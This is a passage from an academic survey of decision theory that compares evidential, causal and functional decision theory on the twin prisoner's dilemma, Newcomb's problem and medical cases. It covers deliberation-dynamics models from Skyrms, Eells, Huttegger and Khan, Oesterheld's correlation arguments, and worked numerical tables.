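Suppose, for example, that d = 2.4x(1 − x), so that d is 0.6 when she is evenly undecided and zero when she is certain either way. With a threshold of 1/3, cooperating looks better to her as long as x is between 1/6 and 5/6. If she starts at 0.5, x therefore rises. Once it passes 5/6, the correlation is too weak to justify cooperating, so x falls again. She ends up 83 percent sure that she will cooperate, with both acts equally good and d exactly 1/3. Skyrms wrote of the same agent in Newcomb's problem that she is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts." She becomes certain that she will defect only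 if she starts below 1/6. With the dollar payoffs, she settles at about 99.96 percent sure that she will cooperate.

An evidential decision theorist in this position has no reason to prefer defecting, but cooperating is impermissible under causal decision theory, so the two theories still give different verdicts. Knowing her own deliberation has not eliminated the correlation between her choice and the other agent's, because she stops deliberating while some of that correlation remains.

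Eells replied in a 1984 article, "Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation". He kept the assumption that the correlation disappears as the agent becomes certain, but dropped the law of motion. His agent also feels some urgency to act, so she avoids staying undecided late in her deliberation. Eells argued that she would then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Huttegger has two objections to this reply. First, how quickly an agent likes to decide is not part of evidential decision theory, so Eells has in effect proposed a new theory. Second, it is unclear why urgency would favour the act that Eells wants. The second objection is especially strong in the twin dilemma, where an agent who is 83 percent sure she will cooperate, thinks both acts equally good and is in a hurry could settle the matter most easily by cooperating.

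### Huttegger's model

Huttegger keeps the law of motion and changes the other assumption. In Skyrms's model, d depends on how sure the agent is of her choice, so when her choice probability stops moving, d stops too. Huttegger lets d shrink on its own, since an agent who is undecided can go on learning about her attitudes. The model concerns Newcomb's problem, with the million in the place of the other agent's cooperation. For the twin dilemma, its assumptions are:

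- The agent's probability of cooperating rises when cooperating has the higher evidential expected payoff, falls when defecting does, and has no tendency to change when they are equal.
- If p is greater than q, then p falls and q rises. If q is greater than p, the reverse happens.
- Once p and q are equal, they stay equal.
- All these quantities change smoothly, and nothing else affects them.

Huttegger calls the second and third assumptions together the "independence dynamics" and calls the set of states where p equals q the "Eells-Jeffrey manifold". At the edges, one act has probability zero and the probabilities conditional on it are undefined, so Huttegger defines the dynamics there by continuity with nearby states.

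Under these assumptions, an agent who starts out undecided always becomes certain that she will defect, whatever her starting point. The next table shows this for an agent who starts with an even chance of cooperating, a cost of 1, a benefit of 3 and a d of 0.6. At each step, x moves by a tenth of the difference between the two expected payoffs (stopping if it reaches 0 or 1), and d falls by a fifth. These step sizes are arbitrary.

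| Step | Chance that she cooperates (x) | p | q | d | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.41 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.05 | −0.85 |
| 14 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.03 | −0.92 |

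At first Huttegger's agent leans towards cooperating, as Skyrms's does. Between the second and third steps, d falls below 1/3 and the two acts briefly look equally good. Skyrms's agent would stop here, but Huttegger's keeps learning about herself, so d keeps falling and defecting comes to look better. Huttegger asks why a sophisticated agent would stop thinking just because two acts look equally good, when her act is still correlated with something she cares about and further thought might tell her more. Even if she did stop, the slightest further fall in d would start her moving towards defection.

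In the table, p and q meet at one half because they move by equal amounts from 0.8 and 0.2. Huttegger does not require this. Under other assumptions, the agent could end up sure that the other agent will defect. This would change how much money she expects, but not what she does.

### What Huttegger's result depends on

The model assumes that p and q converge, so it cannot be a reason to believe that the correlation disappears. Huttegger argues that the assumption is natural if deliberation generates information, and that it fairly represents what Eells and Jeffrey had in mind. The model does answer Skyrms's objection that an evidential theorist's deliberation would get stuck even if Eells and Jeffrey were right about self-knowledge.

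Huttegger doesn't think that p and q always converge. If the agent keeps returning to the same thoughts, she may learn nothing more. Huttegger also thinks she can rationally believe that a predictor knows things about how she makes decisions that she cannot discover by thinking. In both cases, some correlation can remain at the end of deliberation, and the evidential theorist may still take one box.

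The conclusion therefore covers only agents who act with what Huttegger calls integrity. Such an agent regards her choice as depending only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts as correct. Huttegger reasons that if full knowledge of her attitudes did not screen off her act, she would have to think that something else was influencing her, and she would be looking at herself partly as an outside observer would. A causal decision theorist in this position would still take both boxes, but she could not believe that her reasons alone determined her choice.

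This claim is weaker than the philosopher Frank Ramsey's thesis that a person's present choice is never evidence, for her, about the past. It also concerns ideal agents, whereas David Lewis had objected that a decision theory should advise people who know themselves imperfectly. Huttegger answers that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, and that causal decision theory is also demanding, since an agent must identify and weigh every relevant causal relationship. That reply is fair in a dispute between theories, but it doesn't help a person who has to decide what to do about a similar agent and suspects that her self-examination is incomplete.

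Defection does not require complete independence, only that d fall below c/b. Huttegger notes that the relative speeds of the two processes then matter, and the dollar payoffs show how much. Suppose d again starts at 0.6 and loses a fifth of its value at each step, and the agent measures money so that the other's cooperation is worth 3 units to her and her own costs 0.003. After four steps she is certain that she will cooperate, but d does not fall below 0.001 until the twenty-ninth. She therefore cooperates if she acts as soon as she feels certain, and defects only if she continues to examine herself long after that.

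### When the details of the process matter

Under Huttegger's assumptions, p and q approach each other, but the route is unspecified. Khan asked when the route could change the final choice and answered this for two types of problem, each with two acts and two states of the world.

Khan finds all the combinations of p and q for which the two acts have the same expected payoff. In a cube of the agent's possible states of mind, with axes for x, p and q, these combinations form a flat surface, which Khan calls the plane of indifference. On one side of the plane the law of motion moves her towards one act, and on the other side towards the other. The result depends on whether the plane crosses the Eells-Jeffrey manifold. If it does not, every state in which p equals q lies on the same side, so the agent reaches the same decision whichever route she takes.

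Khan proved that in Newcomb's problem and others with the same payoff structure, the plane is parallel to the manifold and never meets it. The additive twin dilemma has this structure. Putting its payoffs into Khan's formula gives the plane p − q = c/b, where c/b is the threshold in the evidential rule. The manifold, where p − q = 0, lies on the defecting side. So if deliberation makes p and q equal, a twin dilemma is not in the class where the details matter.

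The same is true when the payoffs are not additive. Let p be the chance that the other agent stays silent if you do, and q the chance that it stays silent if you defect. With Jeffrey's prison terms, the two acts are equally good when 9p − 4q = 6. The plane defined by this equation is not parallel to the manifold, but they could meet only where p and q are both 1.2, and no probability can exceed 1. In any prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other does, so it must have the higher expected value wherever p equals q.

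The route does matter in a problem called Death in Damascus, where neither act is better in every state. Death has an appointment with Tereza tomorrow and reliably predicts where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving adds 10 to her utility and fleeing subtracts 1. As soon as she leans towards one city, she has reason to think Death will be there and to prefer the other.

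Let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and f the same probability given that she flees. Khan showed that she is indifferent when s + f = 0.9, and that this plane crosses the manifold at right angles. Suppose s is 0.01 and f is 0.99. If they move towards each other by equal amounts, which Khan considers the most plausible case, they meet at 0.5 and she stays. If only f moved, they would meet at 0.01, and she would flee because she would be almost sure that Death was in Damascus.

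A causal theorist who deliberates about this problem ends up fleeing with a probability of 0.474. Under the equal-movement rule, Tereza could match this only by starting with that probability and with s + f already equal to 0.9, in which case deliberating would not have changed her mind. Other rules could also bring her to 0.474, but only if the two processes ran at exactly the right speeds. Khan concludes that the attempt to reconcile evidential and causal decision theory has so far failed for unstable problems.

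Sobel put a similar limit on the argument in a later paper, *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988). He accepted that ideal agents who attend to metatickles plausibly never face a standard Newcomb problem in which the two theories disagree. But he maintained that the theories would still disagree for such agents in some problems without a dominant act, such as the popcorn case.

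### Perfect twins and foreseeable deliberation

Khan's result for the twin dilemma depends on p and q being able to converge, which may not be possible for perfect twins. Skyrms requires an agent's opinions to change coherently, so that nobody can guarantee a profit by offering her bets she considers fair. Suppose she is at first certain that her twin will do whatever she does. She would then give away a bet that pays a dollar if they choose differently. If deliberation later raised her probability of a mismatch to 0.1, she would pay ten cents to get the bet back, losing ten cents whatever happened. A coherent agent who starts with p = 1 and q = 0 must therefore keep d at 1 for as long as she is undecided.

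Skyrms used this argument to prove that no coherent and continuous deliberation can bring evidential and causal decision theory into agreement from every starting point. His example was a game in which a benevolent predictor rewards the agent for acting as predicted, but the step about bets applies equally to perfect twins. Likewise, if Jeffrey's urn can contain only one kind of ticket, the correlation stays perfect until the decision, and the evidential theorist prefers to cooperate throughout. Jeffrey found such a perfect correlation "very hard to swallow as a real possibility", and Skyrms allows that a defender of Eells might rule out such starting opinions, but this would also rule out the twin dilemma with perfect twins.

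Coherence does not freeze d in this way for imperfect twins, but it raises another problem. As Skyrms notes, a coherent agent's present probability for something must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. In Huttegger's model, every undecided agent ends up certain that she will defect. If she could foresee this, she would have to be certain of it from the start and would have nothing to deliberate about. Huttegger's process therefore suits an agent who knows her motives and her decision rule but cannot yet tell which act they will lead her to choose.

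## The evidentialist reply that knowing the reasons is not knowing where they lead

Evidential decision theorists who favour cooperation consider an agent who knows what she wants, what she believes and how she makes decisions, but has not finished thinking. They accept that this self-knowledge stops her from treating smoking as a sign of a lesion. But they argue that she can still learn about a twin from her own choice, because the twin's choice depends on the conclusion of the same reasoning, which she doesn't know yet.

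Ahmed defends a position of this kind in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), and Terence Horgan held a similar combination of views earlier. In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981), Horgan advised the agent to act as if her choice could influence the prediction, without supposing that it does. Yet Price lists Horgan's article among statements of the tickle defence in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011).

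### How the study accounts for the choice

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, defends the first half of this position with a case that Eliezer Yudkowsky invented. Researchers find that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A second study then finds that most gum-chewers have a gene called CGTA, and reports these death rates:

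| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Does not chew gum | 99% | 11% |

Chewing gum lowers the risk of death both for people with the gene and for people without it, apparently because chewing produces saliva that kills the bacteria. Chewers die more often only because they are more likely to have the gene, which causes both abscesses and a tendency to chew.

Suppose that 95 percent of chewers have the gene CGTA and 5 percent of non-chewers do. About 85 percent of chewers then die of abscesses, against 15 percent of non-chewers. A reader who treats her own chewing as evidence about her genes, as she would a stranger's, won't chew gum. But if she thinks her choice gives no evidence about her genes, and gives herself an even chance of having CGTA, her estimated risk of death is 49 percent if she chews and 55 percent if she doesn't, so she should chew.

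Oesterheld argues that an evidential decision theorist can reason in the second way. The people in the study presumably did not know that gum protects against abscesses, so the gene probably led them to chew by making them like gum. The reader, by contrast, decides by applying a rule for acting on evidence to the study's results, and these together explain her choice whether or not she has the gene.

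Oesterheld compares the reader's choice in the gum case to a wet lawn. Suppose that it rains on 20 percent of days, that a sprinkler runs on half of all days whatever the weather, and that either is enough to wet the grass. Someone who sees wet grass should raise their probability of rain from 20 to 33 percent. If they then learn that the sprinkler has been running, they should go back to 20 percent, because the sprinkler would have wetted the grass without any rain. This inference is called explaining away. In the gum case, the reader's reasoning corresponds to the sprinkler and the gene to the rain.

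The argument requires less self-knowledge than Eells's does. The agent need not know how much she likes gum, only that her liking doesn't determine her choice. Ahmed weakens the self-knowledge requirement in a similar way. As Schwarz reconstructs it in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, Ahmed's argument starts from the assumptions that smoking is worse news than not smoking, that the agent knows this, and that she would refrain only for this reason. If she then refrained, she would learn that she is someone who avoids bad news, which has no bearing on whether she has the lesion. Refraining would therefore not be good news, which contradicts the first assumption.

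Explaining away must cover both acts, because the reader's present probability of having the gene is an average of her probability if she chews and her probability if she refrains. If one act leaves it unchanged, the other must too. Explaining away fails if a craving might overrule her reasoning. Suppose that she doesn't yet know what her reasoning will recommend, and that one carrier in ten would chew even after deciding not to. Her probability of having the gene is then 52 percent if she chews and 47 percent if she refrains, so some of the correlation remains. Her risk of death is still slightly lower if she chews, at 50 percent against 53.

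Schwarz presents a harder case, in which the agent believes that a gene causes cancer and also makes people want to smoke so much that they would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. Anyone with the gene therefore smokes, which is rational by evidential standards. The agent does not have the gene and only slightly prefers smoking, but she can't tell this by introspection. Refraining would be excellent news for her, so according to evidential decision theory she should refrain, even though this does nothing to prevent cancer. Ahmed's argument does not apply, because she doesn't know her own desires well enough to know whether smoking is bad news.

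Schwarz is not fully convinced that the story is coherent. We have to imagine someone who can't tell whether she wants a cigarette more than she wants to avoid cancer. Price quotes Paul Horwich's reply that other contrived medical cases are as unrealistic as Newcomb's problem and so can't supply authoritative intuitions. An evidentialist has to be careful with this reply, since perfect twins are unrealistic too.

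### Why the same step leaves the twin's correlation in place

The reader of the gum study might make her choice because she likes gum or because of an argument about gum. Only the liking is a sign of the gene. Once she knows that the argument explains her choice, she need not suppose that the liking played a part.

In the twin dilemma, shared reasoning connects the two agents, because the twin knows the same rules, wants the same things and thinks about them in the same way. If the agent finds that she cooperated because of her reasoning rather than a passing mood, she has more reason to expect her twin to cooperate, since a mood might have been hers alone. Suppose that each twin follows the shared reasoning nine times in ten and otherwise tosses a coin, and that the agent has no idea what the reasoning will recommend. Then d is 0.81 if she doesn't know whether her act will come from the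 reasoning or the coin, and rises to 0.90 if she knows it will come from the reasoning.

An agent may know every consideration that goes into her reasoning and still not know what conclusion it leads to. In Hofstadter's comparison with schoolchildren, the problem is 507 divided by 13. A pupil can know both numbers, how to do long division, and that a pupil next door has the same problem, but she can't say what the other pupil will write until she works out the answer herself. When she gets 39, she learns something about both her own answer and the other pupil's.

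This is a problem for Eells's claim that M, the agent's beliefs and desires, screens off her act from the other agent's. Even if M also includes her decision rule, knowing M makes her act uninformative to her only if she sees at once what M implies, and so is certain what she will do. If she needs time to work that out, she can know M and still be unsure what she will do, so her act can still give her evidence about the other agent.

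The evidentialist reply also casts doubt on Huttegger's claim that if an agent's self-knowledge fails to screen off her act, she must think something besides her own reasons is influencing her. A twin can instead think that her beliefs, desires and decision rule alone determine her choice, that her twin has the same ones, and that she has not yet worked out which choice they lead to.

Ahmed allows that the tickle defence applies to a prisoner's dilemma if the players are alike only in their beliefs and desires. But a player may reasonably suppose that the other also reasons from his beliefs and desires as she does. With the dollar payoffs, she needs to give this only a small probability for the defence to fail.

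A defender of Eells could answer that the correlation must still disappear when the agent reaches her conclusion. Schwarz considers a similar suggestion by Ahmed, that an agent who doesn't know she wants to smoke will find out as she becomes confident that she will. Schwarz replies that if she is certain she will smoke, she has already made up her mind, and the expected value of not smoking is no longer defined. If she isn't certain, smoking is still bad news. Likewise, a twin who hasn't yet decided can still learn something from deciding.

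She might conclude that she should cooperate, infer that her twin has concluded the same, and then decide to defect for the extra thousand. But her twin can have the same second thought. If she ends up defecting for this reason, so does he, and they get $1,000 each. She was wrong to think she already knew how her reasoning would end, because her first conclusion was only a stage in it.

Oesterheld makes a related point about a player called Dennis, who would like the rational policy to be that everyone cooperates except Dennis. Nobody else cares about Dennis's name. Dennis wants to defect while all the others cooperate, and another player, Dana, wants the same for herself. If this reasoning leads Dennis to defect, he should expect it to lead Dana to defect too.

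A causal decision theorist can grant that her choice is evidence about her twin and still say that cooperating would be a mistake, because she would have had $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the twin did. Horgan argued that this defence is circular. According to Price, Horgan noticed that two-boxers always justify their choice by returning to the same claims about what would have happened otherwise. In the twin dilemma, such claims hold the other player's choice fixed while varying one's own, and the dispute is about whether a player should deliberate that way. This doesn't show that the causal theorist is wrong. David Lewis, who was one, also thought that neither side could refute the other.

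### A model with a shared procedure

The hidden-trait model, in which d shrinks as the agent becomes surer of her trait, suits agents with similar temperaments, but agents who may reason similarly require a different model.

Let r be the probability that the other agent runs the same procedure as she does on this question. (In an earlier table, r was instead the chance that the two choices match.) If he runs it, he makes the same choice as she does; otherwise he cooperates with probability y, whatever she chooses. Let x be her probability that the procedure will lead her to cooperate. Suppose she is not yet certain either way, and that her choice gives her no evidence about y or about whether he runs the procedure.

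If she cooperates, the other agent cooperates either because he shares the procedure or because he happened to cooperate independently:

p = r + (1 − r)y

If she defects, he cooperates only if he doesn't share the procedure and cooperates independently:

q = (1 − r)y

Subtracting gives:

d = p − q = r

Her opinion about her own choice, x, appears in neither conditional probability. In the next table, r is 0.6 and y is 0.3.

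| Her probability of cooperating (x) | Probability that the other cooperates | Given that she cooperates | Given that she defects | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Thinking about her motives may make her much surer of what she will do, and so more confident that the other agent will cooperate. But d stays at 0.6, whereas it would fall in the hidden-trait model.

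In Jeffrey's urn model, each twin draws a separate ticket, so an agent who knows what proportion of the tickets are marked "cooperate" learns nothing about her twin's ticket from her own. In the present model, there is a chance of r that both agents act on a single ticket. Even if she knows exactly what is in the urn, she must look at her ticket to find out what the other agent will do.

Two discoveries would change d. If she learns what the procedure recommends and is certain to follow it, x becomes 1 or 0. One of the two conditional probabilities is then undefined, because she can't condition on an act she is certain not to perform. If instead she learns whether the other agent shares her procedure, d becomes 1 or 0. When r is 0.6, there is a 60% chance she will learn that the correlation is perfect and a 40% chance she will learn that there is none. Further inquiry may therefore change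 her decision, but she can't say in advance that it will weaken the correlation.

Since d equals r, she should cooperate if r is above c/b. With the dollar payoffs, this means a chance of more than one in a thousand that they share a procedure. Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game has 20 players. A player who cooperates gives $2 to each of the other 19, and a player who defects keeps $5. If each of the others has a probability r of sharing her procedure, her cooperating raises the expected number of other cooperators by 19r. She therefore gains an expected $38r and gives up $5, so she should cooperate if r is above about 13 percent. Oesterheld would cooperate in some games of this kind, but doubts that people on Earth often meet the conditions for it.

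She should not use the rate at which similar agents agree as her estimate of r, because independent agents sometimes agree too. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes an opponent whose decision is 80 percent correlated with the player's, so that he cooperates with probability 0.8 if the player cooperates. If he also defects with probability 0.8 when the player defects, and independent agents are as likely to cooperate as to defect, r is only 0.6. Two independent agents who each cooperate 90 percent of the time will match 82 percent of the time, even though r is zero.

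A long record of choices might not help either. Oesterheld points out that if two similar agents always gave the same answer to a repeated problem, an observer would find no correlation in the record, because neither choice ever varied. In this argument, d describes what an agent should expect before she knows the answer, and two identical machines can have a d of 1 for someone who has never seen either run.

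The result also assumes that her choice gives no evidence about whether the other agent shares her procedure. Suppose she would cooperate only because of an argument that few people find convincing. The chance of a shared procedure might be 0.2 if she cooperates and 0.8 if she defects. With y still at 0.3, p falls to 0.44, q falls to 0.06, and d is 0.38. The evidence her choice gives about the other agent therefore depends partly on her reasons for making it.

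### Agents who do not act on the same reason

Oesterheld states the general principle that if someone acts only because of a reason X, her act gives her no evidence about whether agents who don't know or care about X will do the same.

People apply the principle all the time without noticing. In Oesterheld's example, Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. When Bob hurts his left arm, someone who saw Anna will expect him to bandage his left arm, not his right arm or Anna's. Anna knows she used the bandage to stop the bleeding. Her act is evidence that other people who are bleeding will do something similar, but not that people in general like to put bandages on things.

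So r must be the chance that the other agent is moved by the reason that would actually move her. If she would cooperate because her choice is evidence about the other player, she needs him to be weighing that argument too. Oesterheld imagines a game against 19 people who make fun of this argument at every opportunity. Cooperating with them for this reason would be pointless, however much they resembled her in other ways.

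The principle can undermine the case for cooperation between the two sisters who share an upbringing. Suppose the elder has studied decision theory and the younger has never heard of it. If the elder cooperates purely because of the evidential argument, the argument accounts for her choice, as the study accounted for the reader's choice about gum. Her cooperation is then no evidence of how strongly their upbringing influenced either of them. It is also no evidence that her sister followed the same argument, since her sister doesn't know it. Her own choice should therefore not change what she expects her sister to do, so under evidential decision theory she should defect.

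It can be hard to say when two agents have the same reason, because a detailed enough description makes everyone's reasons at least slightly different, and a loose enough one gives everyone the same reason, namely to get what they want. Oesterheld has no general rule for choosing between descriptions, and compares the problem to finding the maxim behind an act in Kant's ethics. But Oesterheld suspects that the problem of correlation, unlike Kant's, has a correct solution, which would follow from a full account of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains her. Nobody has yet given such an account, so r is still a matter of judgment.

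### Whether a shared procedure is just another shared trait

A critic can object that the evidentialist's distinction between the gene and the twin is arbitrary, and that if knowing one's motives is enough to dismiss the evidence about a gene, it should also be enough to dismiss the evidence about a twin. A way of reasoning is also a trait that genes and training help to produce. Oesterheld says that the correlation between similar decision procedures is logical and, unlike the one in the gum case, involves no common cause. But two people who reason alike usually do so because of something in their past, and two copies have a common original.

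Price offers a test for which correlations an agent should take into account, and it doesn't require deciding what counts as reasoning. Price agrees with the tickle defence that a smoker who takes her choice as a sign of the gene has made a mistake, but places the mistake in her probabilities, not in her rule for choosing. The test is whether the correlation would survive if a random device assigned people to their options. If a lottery decided who smoked, non-smokers would have the gene as often as smokers, so an agent should ignore that correlation. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor really can see the future, people assigned by lottery to take one box would still find the million, so an agent should take that correlation into account.

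The test is clear, but it groups ordinary twins with smokers. If a lottery made one twin cooperate, her twin in the next room would be no more likely to cooperate. Price similarly says that any halfway realistic predictor in Newcomb's problem would fail to foresee a random choice, so Newcomb problems with such predictors belong with the medical cases.

Price also argues that a deliberating agent cannot regard her act as correlated with anything she could in principle find out before she decides, because she could use the information to break the correlation. This threatens the twin case, because if her twin chose an hour ago, someone could tell her what he did and she could then do the opposite.

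The evidentialist can answer that both arguments change the problem. A lottery replaces the agent's reasoning with a process that her twin does not share. A pupil who wrote down a random number instead of dividing 507 by 13 would learn nothing about her neighbour's answer, but two pupils who both do the division can still be expected to agree. And if someone tells the agent what her twin did, she faces a different question from the one he faced. Neither argument shows what she should expect when she has been told nothing and is still reasoning.

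Price could insist that a free agent must think of her choice as if it had no causes, and so as if it were random. The defender of cooperation disagrees, and thinks that an agent can deliberate freely while regarding her choice as the result of reasoning that someone else is also doing. The pupil seems to do this, since she does the sum for herself and can say throughout that her neighbour will get whatever answer she gets.

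An agent who knows her motives and her decision rule may still be unsure what they will lead her to do. The evidentialist can also use this remaining uncertainty to distinguish the medical case from the twin dilemma, which works better than contrasting traits with reasoning. In the usual medical case, the uncertainty has nothing to do with the gene, which she has or lacks however her reasoning comes out. In the twin dilemma, it is also uncertainty about the other agent's choice. The same test works for a gene that makes people reason in a certain way. Her choice may be evidence of such a gene while she doesn't know how she reasons. Once she knows her rule, she normally learns nothing more about the gene by following the rule to its conclusion, but she does learn what a twin with the same rule and motives will do.

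The word "normally" matters because uncertainty about her own conclusion can also preserve a medical correlation. Suppose the subjects of a gum study had all read the research and reasoned about it just as she does. They differed only in how much they liked gum, and the gene increases that liking. She knows exactly how much she likes gum, but she doesn't know how much carriers usually like it, only that most of them decided to chew. She also hasn't worked out whether she likes gum enough to make chewing worthwhile. If she concludes that she does, she will learn that she belongs with the chewers, among whom the gene is common. Her conclusion is therefore evidence about the gene, even though she already knew her motives.

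In Yudkowsky's story, the subjects had not read the research, so the reader's reasoning can explain her choice in a way that it could not explain theirs. An evidentialist who relies on this difference should accept that in the altered study, refraining would be a good sign and might be the right choice. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* goes further, arguing that the tickle defence fails to apply even to the standard medical version and that evidential reasoning gives good advice there without it. Someone who finds that advice unacceptable can still chew gum and cooperate with a twin, but must justify treating the two cases differently by what the study's subjects knew and how they decided.

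## The functional reply that the choice is the output of a shared computation

The evidentialist's case for cooperating holds only while the agent is unsure what she will conclude. Functional decision theorists also cooperate with a twin, but their case doesn't depend on this uncertainty. They hold that the reasoning she is carrying out settles both her choice and her twin's.

### The definition

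Yudkowsky and Soares write all three theories in the same form. For each option a, the agent imagines a world in which she takes it and works out the expected value of her payoff V in that world. She then takes the option with the highest figure. The theories differ only in how she builds the imagined world:

- **Evidential:** maximise E(V | act = a)
- **Causal:** maximise E(V | do(act = a))
- **Functional:** maximise E(V | do(F = a))

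Under the evidential rule, the agent supposes she has learned of her act and revises all her other beliefs to fit. The "do" in the other two rules comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It applies to a graph whose arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. The agent sets one variable to a chosen value, cuts the arrows that lead into it, and recalculates the probabilities of the variables downstream, leaving all others unchanged.

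F is the output of the agent's decision function, a fixed mathematical function that takes her beliefs, her graph and her observations and returns an act. She can use a variable for this output without knowing its value, just as she can write down 6288 + 1048 without working out the sum.

The graph must therefore show logical dependence as well as causal dependence. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even if neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the sum. But if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other in this way. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. When a functional decision theorist imagines acting differently, she keeps connections like the one between the displays and drops those like the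 one between the colours.

### The twin dilemma on the graph

For twins, the graph needs only four variables. Arrows run from F to the agent's act and her twin's act, and from both acts to V. Suppose each twin independently has a 1 in 100 chance of a tremble, in which she does the opposite of what F returns.

A causal decision theorist intervenes on her own act. This cuts the arrow from F, so her twin's chance of cooperating stays the same, and defecting pays $1,000 more than cooperating.

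A functional decision theorist intervenes on F, and she cooperates because setting F to "cooperate" gives her the higher expected payoff. If she sets F to "cooperate", each twin cooperates with probability 0.99, and her expected payoff is $990,010. If she sets it to "defect", each twin cooperates with probability 0.01, and her expected payoff is $10,990.

The causal theorist will object that defecting is better whatever the twin does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer, as Horgan does, that this objection assumes what is in dispute. They compare holding the twin's act fixed to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

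### Why introspection does not cut the link

Suppose the agent examines her motives and decision rule and becomes increasingly sure that F will return "cooperate". The next table compares what she learns about her twin by conditioning on her act with what changes when she intervenes on F.

| Her credence that F returns "cooperate" | d, conditioning on her act | Gap in her twin's chance of cooperating, intervening on F |
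|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 |

The middle column falls, as Eells and Jeffrey would expect. When she is almost certain of her conclusion, the most likely explanation for defecting would be a tremble, and her trembles are no evidence about her twin. The last column stays the same because better self-knowledge changes only the probability she gives to F, and an intervention discards that probability.

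Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the same worry in Newcomb's problem. An agent who is nearly sure that she will take one box is also nearly sure that the opaque box is full, so why doesn't she take both? They answer that to evaluate taking both, she must imagine her function returning a different output, in which case the predictor's forecast would also have been different.

This shows that the functional rule is immune to the tickle defence, but only because the graph already has an arrow from F to the twin's act. Without that arrow, the same formula recommends defecting. So the functional theorist still has to explain why the arrow belongs there.

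### Two calculators and a pair of dice

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, which presents an earlier version of the functional theory, Yudkowsky (2010) argues for the arrow by comparing two kinds of uncertainty. In the first case, someone rolls a die, writes down the result, and sends copies in sealed envelopes to Mongolia and Neptune. At each place, a helper rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. The two sums are correlated, but anyone who has read the number in the envelope learns nothing about one sum from the other.

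In the second case, a calculator at each place is about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer inspects both machines, transistor by transistor, and finds them in working order. She doesn't do the multiplication, but a reliable source tells her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each a probability of one half. She is practically certain that the first calculator won't show 669,186 while the second shows 669,168. If her inspection had screened off one display from the other, she would have to give that outcome a probability of one quarter.

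Complete knowledge of the physical causes therefore screens off the sums but not the displays. To fix this, Yudkowsky adds a variable for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. An agent who knows her beliefs, desires and decision rule may still not know what choice they produce, like the observer who has inspected the transistors or the pupil who has not yet divided 507 by 13.

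Yudkowsky accepts that a logically omniscient observer, who knew everything that followed from her beliefs, would find no remaining correlation. The argument for the arrow is therefore about reasoners with logical uncertainty, and so far evidentialists argue the same way. Functional theorists go further and keep the arrow even when the uncertainty is gone.

Yudkowsky also has two objections to Eells's later version of the tickle defence. First, the agent must keep revising the probability of her own decision, with no guarantee that the process will end. Second, the defence leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem as well as to chew gum in the CGTA case. Yudkowsky wants her to chew gum and take one box, but an evidentialist who used the defence in only one of these cases would need a reason for the difference.

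The graph is meant to provide that reason. In one version of the gum case, the gene determines which of two decision procedures a person runs, but it doesn't affect what either procedure returns. If the carriers' procedure had returned "avoid gum", every carrier would have avoided gum and still had the gene. A carrier who imagines this sees no benefit in avoiding gum, so she chews it, whether or not she has noticed an urge.

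Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same result for a smoker who can't tell whether she likes smoking. If she has the lesion with probability p, smoking is worth p times $1,000 more than not smoking. They think the problem reveals a fundamental weakness in evidential theory. But they also call the problem badly confused, concede that the tickle defence can deal with it, and recommend that philosophers abandon it for less contrived examples.

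### Supposing that a function returns something else

The functional rule has a problem that the evidential rule avoids. If F returns "cooperate" for a given input, it does so by mathematical necessity, so an agent who imagines it returning "defect" is imagining something impossible.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that nobody has a good account of how to suppose that a function returns an output it does not return. Mathematicians often suppose something false to derive a contradiction, but anything follows from a contradiction. If the agent reasoned this way, she could conclude that if F had returned "defect", her twin would have both defected and cooperated. The agent's imagined probabilities would also be incoherent, because she would still be certain of elementary arithmetic, which together with the definition of F implies that F does not return "defect".

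Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory, but regard it as a technical difficulty. Mathematicians reason well about conjectures that may turn out to be false. In a deterministic world, a causal decision theorist also has to imagine acts that could not have happened.

Yudkowsky's earlier answer was that a deliberating agent imagines impossible worlds without knowing that they are impossible, because she hasn't finished the calculation. This works for an undecided agent, and even for one who is 99.9 percent sure of her conclusion. It doesn't work in the last row of the table, where she is certain that F returns "cooperate" and must suppose otherwise. So unless someone can explain how to suppose a known mathematical falsehood, functional theorists can claim only that their argument holds when the agent's self-knowledge falls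 short of certainty. That may be enough for human beings, who are rarely justified in being certain of what they will decide.

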